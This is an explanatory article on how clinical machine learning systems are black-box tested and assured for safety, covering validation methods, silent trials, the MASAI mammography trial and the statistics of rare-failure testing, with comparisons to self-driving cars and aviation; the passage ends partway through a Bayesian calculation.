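# Black-box testing and safety assurance of machine learning in medicine, compared with cars and aviation

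## What is a black-box test of a clinical machine learning system?

In a black-box test, testers give a computer system cases and score its answers without examining how it produced them. Much of the evidence about machine learning in medicine comes from such tests. A company or a hospital collects scans or patient records for which doctors have already settled the right answer, runs the software on them and counts the errors. The method is older than machine learning and works on any software, but it matters more for learned models because reviewers have so little else to check. Many clinical systems are also safety-critical, meaning their failure can cause death or serious injury.

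### Learned behaviour and the missing specification

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, and its software follows rules that engineers wrote down. For example, a document states that the pump must stop once it has delivered the prescribed dose, a few lines of code carry out that requirement, and a reviewer can check the code against the document. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) note in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that developers kept such critical functions tightly defined so that the software would behave predictably.

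IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, describes a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that makes predictions from new data and is produced by an algorithm analysing data rather than by explicit programming. Most commonly, developers gather examples with known answers, called labels. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its predictions are close to the labels. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, explains that a deep neural network can have millions or billions of parameters, which the algorithm changes to reduce a "loss function", a measure of the errors on the training examples. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even a model with zero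 loss on its training examples can make errors on new ones.

Detecting brain haemorrhage was an early medical use of deep learning. In *Advanced machine learning in action*, Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 37,074 head CT studies from Geisinger, a US health system, and tested it on 9,499 others. This kind of training doesn't require anyone to write rules for how bright a bleed is or what shape it takes. Older image software relied on visual features that engineers chose by hand, as the National Academies point out, whereas a deep network learns even its features from the images.

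So no document sets out, scan by scan, what the model should do and why. Requirements documents still exist. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives a software requirements specification as an example of the documentation that makers of radiology triage software must have. But for the learned part, such a document can mostly state targets like "flag at least 90% of haemorrhages", which set an overall rate without specifying the correct output for any particular patient. Habli and colleagues go further, arguing that no concrete specification can fully represent the intended function of a clinical AI system, because that function is so diverse and developers and clinicians understand it only partially. In practice, labelled test cases stand in for the missing specification. Their value is limited by the accuracy of their labels, and they cover only the patients whose data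 somebody happened to collect.

### Two meanings of "black box"

People use the phrase both for a system they cannot get inside and for a system nobody can understand, and the confusion causes trouble.

The access-based meaning of "black-box" comes from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adopts this meaning. An auditor with black-box access can design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal computations and, in this paper's definition, train the model further. Grey-box access gives a partial view, such as the probabilities behind an answer. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" for information about how developers made and deployed the system, including its training data and documentation. *From Transparency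 to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but argues that every audit should have at least that much because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit.

"Black box" can also mean a system whose internal workings are not transparent or readily understandable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the phrase this way in its glossary, and IMDRF uses it in much the same way. A system can be a black box in this sense even to a developer who has all its parameters. According to the National Academies, the internals of large networks are so hard to interpret that engineers cannot inspect them to find errors or gaps in what the training data covered.

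Lack of access to a system and difficulty understanding it are separate problems. A vendor might sell a risk score that adds up five numbers but keep the formula secret. The hospital would then have only black-box access, though anyone who saw the formula would quickly understand it. A neural network that detects haemorrhages can be hard to understand even if its maker publishes all its parameters. In the term "black-box testing", "black box" refers to access. The term describes how the tester works, and a tester with full white-box access may still choose this method.

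### Verification, risk and the safety case

Safety engineers distinguish verification from validation. *From X-Rays to AI*, RAPS's guide to US radiology regulation, defines verification as confirmation that developers built a system correctly and that it meets its specified requirements. Validation checks whether the product is fit for its use. A triage tool can pass verification by returning every result within two minutes and meeting its accuracy target, then fail validation because the radiologists never open the list it reorders. Machine learning researchers often use "validation set" to mean the data they use to adjust a model during development, which RAPS lists as tuning data, so good results on a validation set do not validate the system in the engineers' sense.

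A hazard is a state of the system or its use that could lead to harm. For example, an urgent scan left unread is a hazard because the patient may suffer brain damage. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent moderate injury can both be large risks. No system has zero risk, so the National Academies define safety as risk below a level that society tolerates in a given context. They expect that engineers, companies, regulators and the public will have to negotiate that level. Deciding whether a system is safe therefore requires value judgments as well as test data.

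Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. In many industries, it usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Black-box test results can supply some of that evidence, but an accuracy figure supports the argument only if someone explains why the test patients resemble the patients in that setting and why the remaining errors will not harm too many of them.

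### What an error does

How much an error matters depends on what the clinical system is for. Four kinds cover most of the ground.

Image-reading systems look for disease in scans, X-rays or photographs. The eCFR describes detection and diagnosis software in radiology as informing the clinician's decisions without replacing a complete review of the image. But IMDRF warns of automation bias, a tendency of users to rely on automated systems over their own knowledge or skills. A radiologist affected by it may miss a fracture that the software failed to mark. The FDA gives the example of a more autonomous product that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist, so no radiologist could catch a missed fracture before the report is written.

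Risk alert systems monitor a patient's vital signs or records and warn staff when something looks wrong. If an alert fails to sound, staff are in roughly the same position as without the system, unless they have come to treat silence as reassurance. False alarms do harm more slowly, because people who receive too many warnings stop paying attention to them. IMDRF lists this effect, called alert fatigue, among the risks.

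AI Clinician, a treatment recommender built by researchers at Imperial College London, proposes treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It analyses 48 features of the patient's electronic record and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for each four-hour window. Habli and colleagues point out that electronic records cannot capture the fluid a patient loses unmeasured, for instance through the skin and breath, so the software could recommend more fluid for someone whom a clinician can see already has too much. Such a system is also hard to score, because clinicians disagree about how to treat sepsis and a tester therefore has no agreed set of correct answers. When Habli and colleagues wrote in 2020, its developers had evaluated it only on past records, without anyone following its advice.

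Generative assistants draft notes, summarise records or answer questions in ordinary language. Many are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies use in their own products. Their typical error is a false or missing statement in otherwise fluent text, and the harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. IMDRF also lists the risk that a medical device will perform worse after a third party changes the general-purpose model inside it, and the hospital may not notice the change.

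### An example: sorting head CT scans

Consider a hypothetical hospital that performs 10,000 head CT scans a year, of which 500 show a haemorrhage. A software tool analyses each scan as it arrives and moves suspected haemorrhages to the front of the radiologist's queue. Real products do this. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes an emergency department that switched from reading scans in order of arrival to reading them in order of urgency after installing a commercial haemorrhage detector. Under the eCFR, this type of triage software does not remove cases from the queue or point to a location in the image, and the standard of care remains the default for every scan.

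Two figures summarise how well such a tool sorts. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. For realistic values, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, averaged the published results of 12 haemorrhage tools that the FDA had cleared for sale, and got a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 93.4%. A tool that performed exactly at that average would sort the invented hospital's year like this:

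| | Haemorrhage | No haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 468 | about 624 |
| Not flagged | 32 | about 8,876 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 |

More than half of the flagged scans would show no haemorrhage, despite the high specificity, because patients without a haemorrhage outnumber those with one by 19 to 1.

The 32 missed scans are the obvious worry. None of them is lost, since a radiologist will read every one. What changes is when. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, express the average wait of patients who have the disease as

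average wait = sensitivity × wait of flagged scans + (1 − sensitivity) × wait of unflagged scans

Suppose scans waited an average of 120 minutes before the hospital bought the tool, and flagged scans now wait 10. Reordering the queue does not add reading time, so if all scans take equally long to read, the average over all 10,000 stays at 120 minutes and the wait for unflagged scans rises to about 133. The formula then gives patients with a haemorrhage an average wait of about 18 minutes, down from 120. That is a large gain, but the average does not show that the 32 haemorrhage patients whose scans were not flagged now wait about 13 minutes longer than they would without the tool.

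Several more things have to go wrong for one of those patients to be harmed. The scan has to sit in the queue, which happens when the department is busy. Nobody can have another reason to open it early, such as a phone call from a worried emergency doctor. And the delay has to fall in the period when treatment would have helped, which can be short. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* notes that an expanding bleed can cause irreversible damage within the first few hours, and *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports interpretation delays of about four hours outside normal working hours. Thirteen extra minutes on top of such a wait will usually make little difference, though for a few patients it could. The real delay may also be longer than the formula gives, because a radiologist who has learned to trust the flags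 might leave the unflagged scans until later.

Even when a triage tool correctly flags the condition it targets, it can delay other patients. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled departments that read several kinds of brain scan and found that these delays can be substantial for patients with urgent conditions the tool does not target. In the invented hospital, the scan of a patient with dangerous brain swelling but no bleed would be read after any of the 1,092 flagged scans waiting at the same time, including the 624 flagged in error.

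The benefit varies just as much with the setting. Thompson and colleagues modelled a department with one radiologist, ten minutes of reading per scan, disease in 10% of patients, and a tool with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity. In a quiet department with a traffic intensity of 0.3 (where 1 means severe congestion), the tool saved the average diseased patient about two minutes. At 0.8, it saved about an hour. A black-box test of the tool on a fixed set of stored scans would give the same sensitivity and specificity for both departments.

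## What can each kind of outside test establish?

Scoring a system on stored cases is the cheapest test outsiders can run. The other tests also treat the system as a black box, but they use different inputs, and some measure clinicians' decisions or patients' outcomes instead of the software's answers. The table lists the tests roughly by how strong a claim a good result supports. The costs are order-of-magnitude estimates for testing a finished model.

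| Test | What a good result supports | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The model works on new cases from the places that supplied its training data | Days, once labelled data exist |
| External validation | It also works at the other places tested | Weeks to months, mostly to obtain and label data |
| Planned subgroup analysis | It works for particular groups of patients | Little, beyond a larger test set |
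| Stress tests | Its answers withstand particular changes to the input | Days to weeks of engineering |
| Reader study | Clinicians decide better with it, under study conditions | Hundreds of hours of specialists' time |
| Shadow deployment | It works on live data at the hospital concerned | Months, plus a connection to the hospital's systems |
| Randomised trial | Using it changes what happens to patients | Years, and often thousands of patients |

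### Tests on stored data

To test on held-out data, developers set aside part of their data before training and score the finished model on it. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) questioned two manufacturers of healthcare AI for *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*. One trained its model on 75% of its data and kept the other 25% for testing. The test shows whether a model has merely memorised its training examples. Relying on the score means assuming that future patients will resemble those in the collection and that no patient's images are in both parts.

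*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at a Toronto children's hospital for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random 20% of the original data, it reached a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 69% and an AUC of 0.90. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the condition higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These results poorly predicted how the model would perform in the clinic.

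External validation tests the finished model on data from places or times not used to build it. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) tested three haemorrhage detectors this way on 4,027 consecutive head CT scans from a large Swedish emergency hospital. Using consecutive scans matters because people who pick test cases by hand tend to leave out the awkward ones.

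Applying these results to another hospital assumes that it resembles the ones already tested. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* lists two studies of one haemorrhage detector, Rapid ICH. In a multicentre study where about half the scans showed a bleed, specificity was 95.3%, and 95.6% of flagged scans had a bleed. In routine practice at a single hospital, where 12% of scans showed a bleed, specificity was 84.4%, and 44.7% of flagged scans had one. The lower rate of bleeds explains part of the drop from 95.6% to 44.7%, but if the tool had kept its earlier accuracy, about 74% of its flags at the single hospital would have been right.

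Who runs the validation also matters. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 36 commercial products that analyse eye images and 131 studies of them. Researchers independent of the manufacturer conducted only 38% of the studies, and seven of the products had no published peer-reviewed evidence.

A system can perform well on average and still work badly for one group of patients. In a planned subgroup analysis, testers name the groups before seeing any results and score each one separately. Someone who tries twenty ways of dividing the patients can expect about one "significant" difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The analysis also needs enough patients with the disease in each group. Kwong and colleagues reported sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup of their final test and took this as support for the model's safety. They reported 100% sensitivity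 both for girls and for children with swelling on both sides, but of the 75 obstructed kidneys in that test, only six belonged to girls and only one to a child with swelling on both sides.

### Altering the input

A stress test gives the system difficult or damaged cases and measures how often it fails. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives the example of images with severe metal artefacts, which are streaks that an implant can cause. It calls for teams to document such tests before a system influences care.

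Metamorphic testing is a stress test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The tester changes an input in a way that should not alter the answer, then checks that the tool gives the same answer for both versions. For the invented hospital's haemorrhage tool, an engineer could tilt a scan by three degrees, mirror it left to right or save it in another file format. None of these changes removes a bleed. If the flag disappears, the tool must be wrong about one of the two versions, even if no radiologist has read the scan. A tester can therefore run the check on every scan in the archive without paying anyone to label them.

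The kidney model failed on this sort of change. When its developers ran it on 523 newly scanned kidneys, it flagged every one and its AUC fell to 0.50, mainly because the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, some of them unprocessed. The developers had first suspected differences in the patients, since the new ones were younger and more of them had obstructions on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. Once they processed the new images and saved them as JPEGs, the same model's AUC rose to 0.84. Saving a few of the old images as PNGs and comparing the model's answers might have revealed the fault before the model reached the clinic.

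Passing a metamorphic test establishes only that a tool's answers are consistent when its input is changed. A tool that flags every scan would pass every test that expects the answer to stay the same. The test also covers only the changes that someone thought to try. For some changes, a clinician has to judge whether the answer should stay the same. A mirrored head scan still shows a bleed, but mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the wrong side, which would be a finding in a real patient.

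### Testing the clinician and the tool together

A radiologist may ignore a correct flag or believe a wrong one, so a tool's accuracy can differ considerably from the accuracy of the person using it. In the single-hospital study of Rapid ICH, the software alone was right on 85.3% of scans, while a neuroradiologist and the software together were right on 98.7%. A hospital would want to know how accurate the neuroradiologist would have been alone. Järlevi and colleagues estimated joint performance with an idealised model that combined the radiologists' findings with the software's, but this doesn't account for how real radiologists respond to flags.

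Reader studies directly test whether a tool makes clinicians' decisions more accurate. Typically, a group of clinicians reads the same past cases twice, once with the tool and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. Half start with the tool. The organisers then compare both sets of decisions with the settled diagnoses. If ten radiologists read 200 scans twice, they make 4,000 readings, which take 200 hours at three minutes each.

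Reader studies suit tools that offer an opinion for a clinician to accept or reject. For example, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-learning tool for early identification of non-traumatic intracranial hemorrhage etiology*, built a model that infers the cause of a brain bleed, such as an aneurysm or high blood pressure, from a CT scan, and set out to test whether it could help clinicians make a diagnosis. Reader studies suit triage tools less well, because a triage tool mainly affects when a radiologist opens the scan. They could still be used to check whether radiologists look less carefully at scans the tool has not flagged.

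The main weakness of a reader study is its assumption that clinicians behave as they do at work. The readers know that no patient depends on their answers, and nobody interrupts them. Organisers also tend to include a far higher proportion of scans showing disease than clinicians would see on an ordinary shift, to avoid paying specialists to read hundreds of normal scans.

### Shadow deployment

Shadow deployment, also called a silent trial, tests a system in a working hospital. The system processes patients' data in real time, but the staff treating those patients never see its outputs, so its errors cannot affect care. Testers later compare the outputs with the patients' eventual diagnoses. The system must also handle whatever data the hospital's scanners and computers send it. Kwong and colleagues discovered their file-format problem in a silent trial that ran from August to December 2020.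 After fixing the problem and retraining the model, they ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys and measured a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger shadow deployment at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The commercial system can detect 124 findings on a chest X-ray, and the hospitals had to choose which of these should move an X-ray up the reporting queue as possible lung cancer. In June and July 2024, the system silently processed 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by family doctors, which the team used to estimate how many X-rays it would flag. Two months was too short to learn which of these patients had cancer, so the team measured sensitivity on a separate set of 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed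 lung cancer.

| Findings chosen | Known cancers flagged | Live X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

A group of clinicians chose the 32 findings. This showed the hospitals, before any patient's place in the queue changed, how many X-rays would be moved up.

The evidence on missed cancers is weaker. The team assumed, without checking, that 1% of the live patients had a detectable cancer. This assumption hardly affects the estimated specificity of 79.1%, which stays between 78.7% and 79.9% for any assumed rate from 0.5% to 2%. But the paper also reports that 99.95% of unflagged patients would be free of lung cancer, which is less impressive than it sounds because, at the assumed 1% rate, a system that flagged nobody would score 99%. The set of known cancers also left out any that the original radiologist had not reported as an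 abnormality, and those are probably harder to see. Employees of the company that makes the system co-wrote the paper.

Silent trials often skip the check against real diagnoses. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical performance measures, but far fewer reported that anyone had verified the outputs against the clinical truth on site. The review found no formal guidelines for running such trials. Verification is easier when the outcome becomes known without extra work. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. Researchers stored its predictions for 1,052 admissions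 over six months in 2024, kept them hidden from clinicians, and scored them against the actual stays.

However carefully a hospital runs it, a shadow deployment cannot measure benefit, because nobody acts on the outputs.

### The MASAI trial

In a randomised trial, people act on the system's outputs, and chance decides which patients get the new system. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was a large one within Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, believe it was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening.

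Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites, and 172 declined to take part. After each mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara, version 1.7.0, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more, and radiologists had instructions to look at the mammogram before turning these marks on. The radiologists decided whom to recall for further tests. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to choose which group's mammograms to read.

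The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The table combines them with the earlier results from Hernström and colleagues and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

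| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers per woman screened and made 44% fewer readings, with almost no change in false alarms.

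MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning that it tested whether the interval cancer rate with AI support was higher than the standard rate by less than a fixed margin, here 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the method passed. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Lund University announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases".

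Sensitivity rose significantly. In the AI group, screening found 338 cancers and missed 82, counting interval cancers as misses, which gives a sensitivity of 80%. Sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused trouble (overdiagnosis). The results are fairly reassuring on this point, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and both groups had the same number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. Follow-up lasted only two years, so it is unknown whether fewer women will die.

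### Why a trial is the strongest black-box test

MASAI was a black-box test. The investigators varied how radiologists read the mammograms and counted the results. They could not share the program's source code, which belongs to its maker, but none of their results depended on knowing how it scored an image. The test covered more than usual because it included the radiologists and the hospital's computers as well as the model. For 342 women in the AI group, the software failed and radiologists read the mammograms in the standard way. The investigators still counted these women in the AI group, so the result includes the effect of software failures, which a test on stored images would normally miss.

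Random assignment gives a randomised trial its strength. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites studies without randomisation in which AI-supported screening found 17% and 18% more cancers. The women screened with AI in such studies may have differed from the others in age, risk or something nobody recorded. Randomisation leaves only chance differences between the groups, and statisticians can calculate how large those are likely to be. A trial can also count outcomes that matter to patients, such as a cancer that appears a year after an all-clear, whereas most other tests measure agreement with a label.

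Even so, a trial measures the average effect across its patients. Screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the standard group. This difference could easily be chance, but the overall result could have been the same even if the tool was worse at spotting this one type. The investigators also could not compare results by race or ethnicity, because they did not record either.

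A test result also applies only to the version of the software tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with the newer version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The old version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the new one to 93.5%. The new version is probably better, but this evidence comes from stored images, and no randomised trial of 100,000 women has tested version 2.1. Many studies don't allow this kind of comparison because they don't say which version they tested. In the review of eye-imaging products, only 27% of studies reported the version.

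A different workflow could also change the result. Hernström and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, that used AI in other ways and found only 4–5% more cancers. They suggest that differences in software and workflow could explain the smaller gain. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women in their own trial, the gain in detection was about 20%, and they think the later rise to 29% may reflect radiologists learning to work with the program.

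Randomised trials can also require many participants and take years. MASAI needed about 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare, and its final results came out nearly five years after the first woman joined. A trial of the haemorrhage triage tool would have a further problem, because moving one scan forward pushes others back. If the invented hospital randomised individual scans, the tool would delay scans in the comparison group, and the trial would overstate the tool's benefit. The hospital would do better to switch the tool on and off in randomly chosen weeks.

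### Acceptance testing by the hospital

A hospital that buys a well-tested product still has to check whether it works on site. Medical physicists routinely do this for new equipment such as radiotherapy machines. Mahadevaiah, RV and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics*, set out the same steps for software that advises clinicians.

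Acceptance testing comes first. The vendor usually writes the tests, but runs them in front of the hospital's representatives, who sign a report and approve payment only if the product passes. They check the installation and the user interface, then see what happens when data are missing or wrong, or when the power fails. They also run a small, fixed and representative sample of real cases and compare the product's accuracy with the vendor's claim. During commissioning, the hospital then adapts the software to its own records and workflow and tests it again under local conditions. Quality assurance continues for as long as the product is in use, and staff watch for the effects of software updates and changes in the hospital.

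A physicist at the invented hospital could send 200 past scans, 100 with a haemorrhage and 100 without, through the hospital's own network. A tool that matched the published averages would flag about 94 of the scans with a haemorrhage and about 7 of those without. If it flagged all 200, as the kidney model would have done, the physicist would know within an afternoon that something was wrong with the installation. The physicist could also rerun the same 200 scans after every update to check whether the new version gave different answers.

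A sample of 200 scans cannot reliably detect a modest loss of accuracy, and a result that is statistically compatible with the vendor's claim does not confirm it. The hospital should also withhold its test scans from the vendor, because a good score would not be independent evidence if the vendor had already tuned the tool on them. One maker of mammogram-reading software questioned by Laher and colleagues runs its model at each new site and recalibrates it on local data if the results are poor.

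## How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the invented hospital tests its haemorrhage tool on 1,000 past head CT scans, of which 200 show a haemorrhage. The tool flags 190 of the 200 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800. Its sensitivity in this test is 190/200, or 95%, and its specificity is 720/800, or 90%. Another 1,000 scans would give slightly different figures, so the hospital needs to know how far these could be from the tool's true sensitivity and specificity.

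### The range around a score of 95%

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If testers repeated the test many times with new patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's true sensitivity.

The Wilson method considers every possible true sensitivity p and keeps the values that fit the result. With n patients, scores scatter around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The interval therefore contains every p for which

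|0.95 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200)

If p were 91%, for example, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, so a score of 95% would be about two standard errors above p, which is just at the limit. Solving for both limits gives an interval from 91.0% to 97.3%.

At a sensitivity of 95%, the tool would miss 25 of the hospital's 500 haemorrhages a year, but the interval runs from about 14 to about 45 misses. These are long-run averages, and the count in any single year would also vary by chance. Extra test cases narrow the interval slowly, because its width is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of cases. To halve the width, the hospital would need about 800 scans with a haemorrhage instead of 200.

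In the test, 190 of the 270 flags (70%) were right, but a fifth of the test scans showed a haemorrhage, compared with the hospital's usual one in 20. At the hospital's rate, the tool would correctly flag 475 scans a year and wrongly flag 950, so only one flag in three would be right.

### A perfect score on a few patients

Suppose 20 of the 200 patients with a haemorrhage had previously had brain surgery, and the tool flagged all 20. If its true miss rate for such patients is p, the chance of flagging all 20 is (1 − p)^20. The convention is to rule out any p that would make this result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives p = 0.139, so the tool could still miss up to about 14% of these patients, almost three times its miss rate in the whole test.

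The kidney model from Toronto detected all six obstructed kidneys in girls, a sensitivity of 100%. By the same calculation, that result is compatible with missing up to 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls.

For any number of cases n without a failure, the limit comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Claiming a failure rate below p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p test cases without a failure. For a rate below one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 cases. The formula works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

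A system's true failure rate must be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. A test can allow one failure if it uses more cases, since about 4,700 cases with one failure support the same claim as 3,000 with none.

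The rule also works for periods of time. If the tool never attaches a result to the wrong patient during its first year, the true average could still be as high as three mix-ups a year.

### Road deaths and flight hours

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this rule to self-driving cars. US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To claim a rate no higher than that, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. (Waymo's robotaxis have covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver, according to NetChoice's *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human*, an article from an industry lobby group.)

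The 275-million-mile figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. If the cars cause deaths at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. The same 100 cars could drive that far in two months.

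Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post that quotes Jones, Strigini (2025) replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone can know before allowing that many cars onto the roads. A large fleet produces evidence faster, but it also exposes more people to the cars before anyone knows how safe they are.

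For catastrophic failures of an aircraft system, the usual target is less than one per billion flight hours. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The target is still not absurdly strict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft carries many such systems, which raises the overall risk.

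### Why more testing does not close the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA first considered black-box testing of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy of the system would run for more than a million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but a reliable estimate requires more than one failure.

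Engineers usually fix each fault they find, but the rate of improvement may not predict the final failure rate, because frequent faults tend to appear first and rare ones last. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and found that discovering just the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

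They did find an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. A flight control system may receive ten inputs a second, but a system that receives one a day has far fewer chances to fail during a flight. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check such a system against the same target in about 1.3 years. A head CT tool also receives inputs slowly, at roughly one scan an hour, and a computer could run stored scans through it day and night. The difficulty is finding enough different scans with known answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment works properly and the reference answers are right.

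### Adding what was known before the test

The zero-failure rule ignores everything except the test results. Bayesian statistics instead starts from an observer's degree of belief before the test, called the prior, and revises it as results arrive. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate. After a failure-free time t₀, this observer should believe that

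chance of a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a one in two chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million.

An observer with a stronger prior belief in a system's reliability will be more confident in it after testing, but mostly because they were already confident before. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, from 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system had a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer had to put that chance at 46% before testing.

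Later researchers tried to make such priors easier to defend. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this value", and then assumes the least favourable prior that agrees with it. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered what an expert's limited beliefs can support. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) applied the method to neural networks and warned that some standard priors are dangerously optimistic when failures are rare.

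Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails on at most one case in 10,000 and wants to claim a rate below one in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the first 90% of belief exactly at one in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000, where failure-free cases are slowest to rule it out. After n such cases, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

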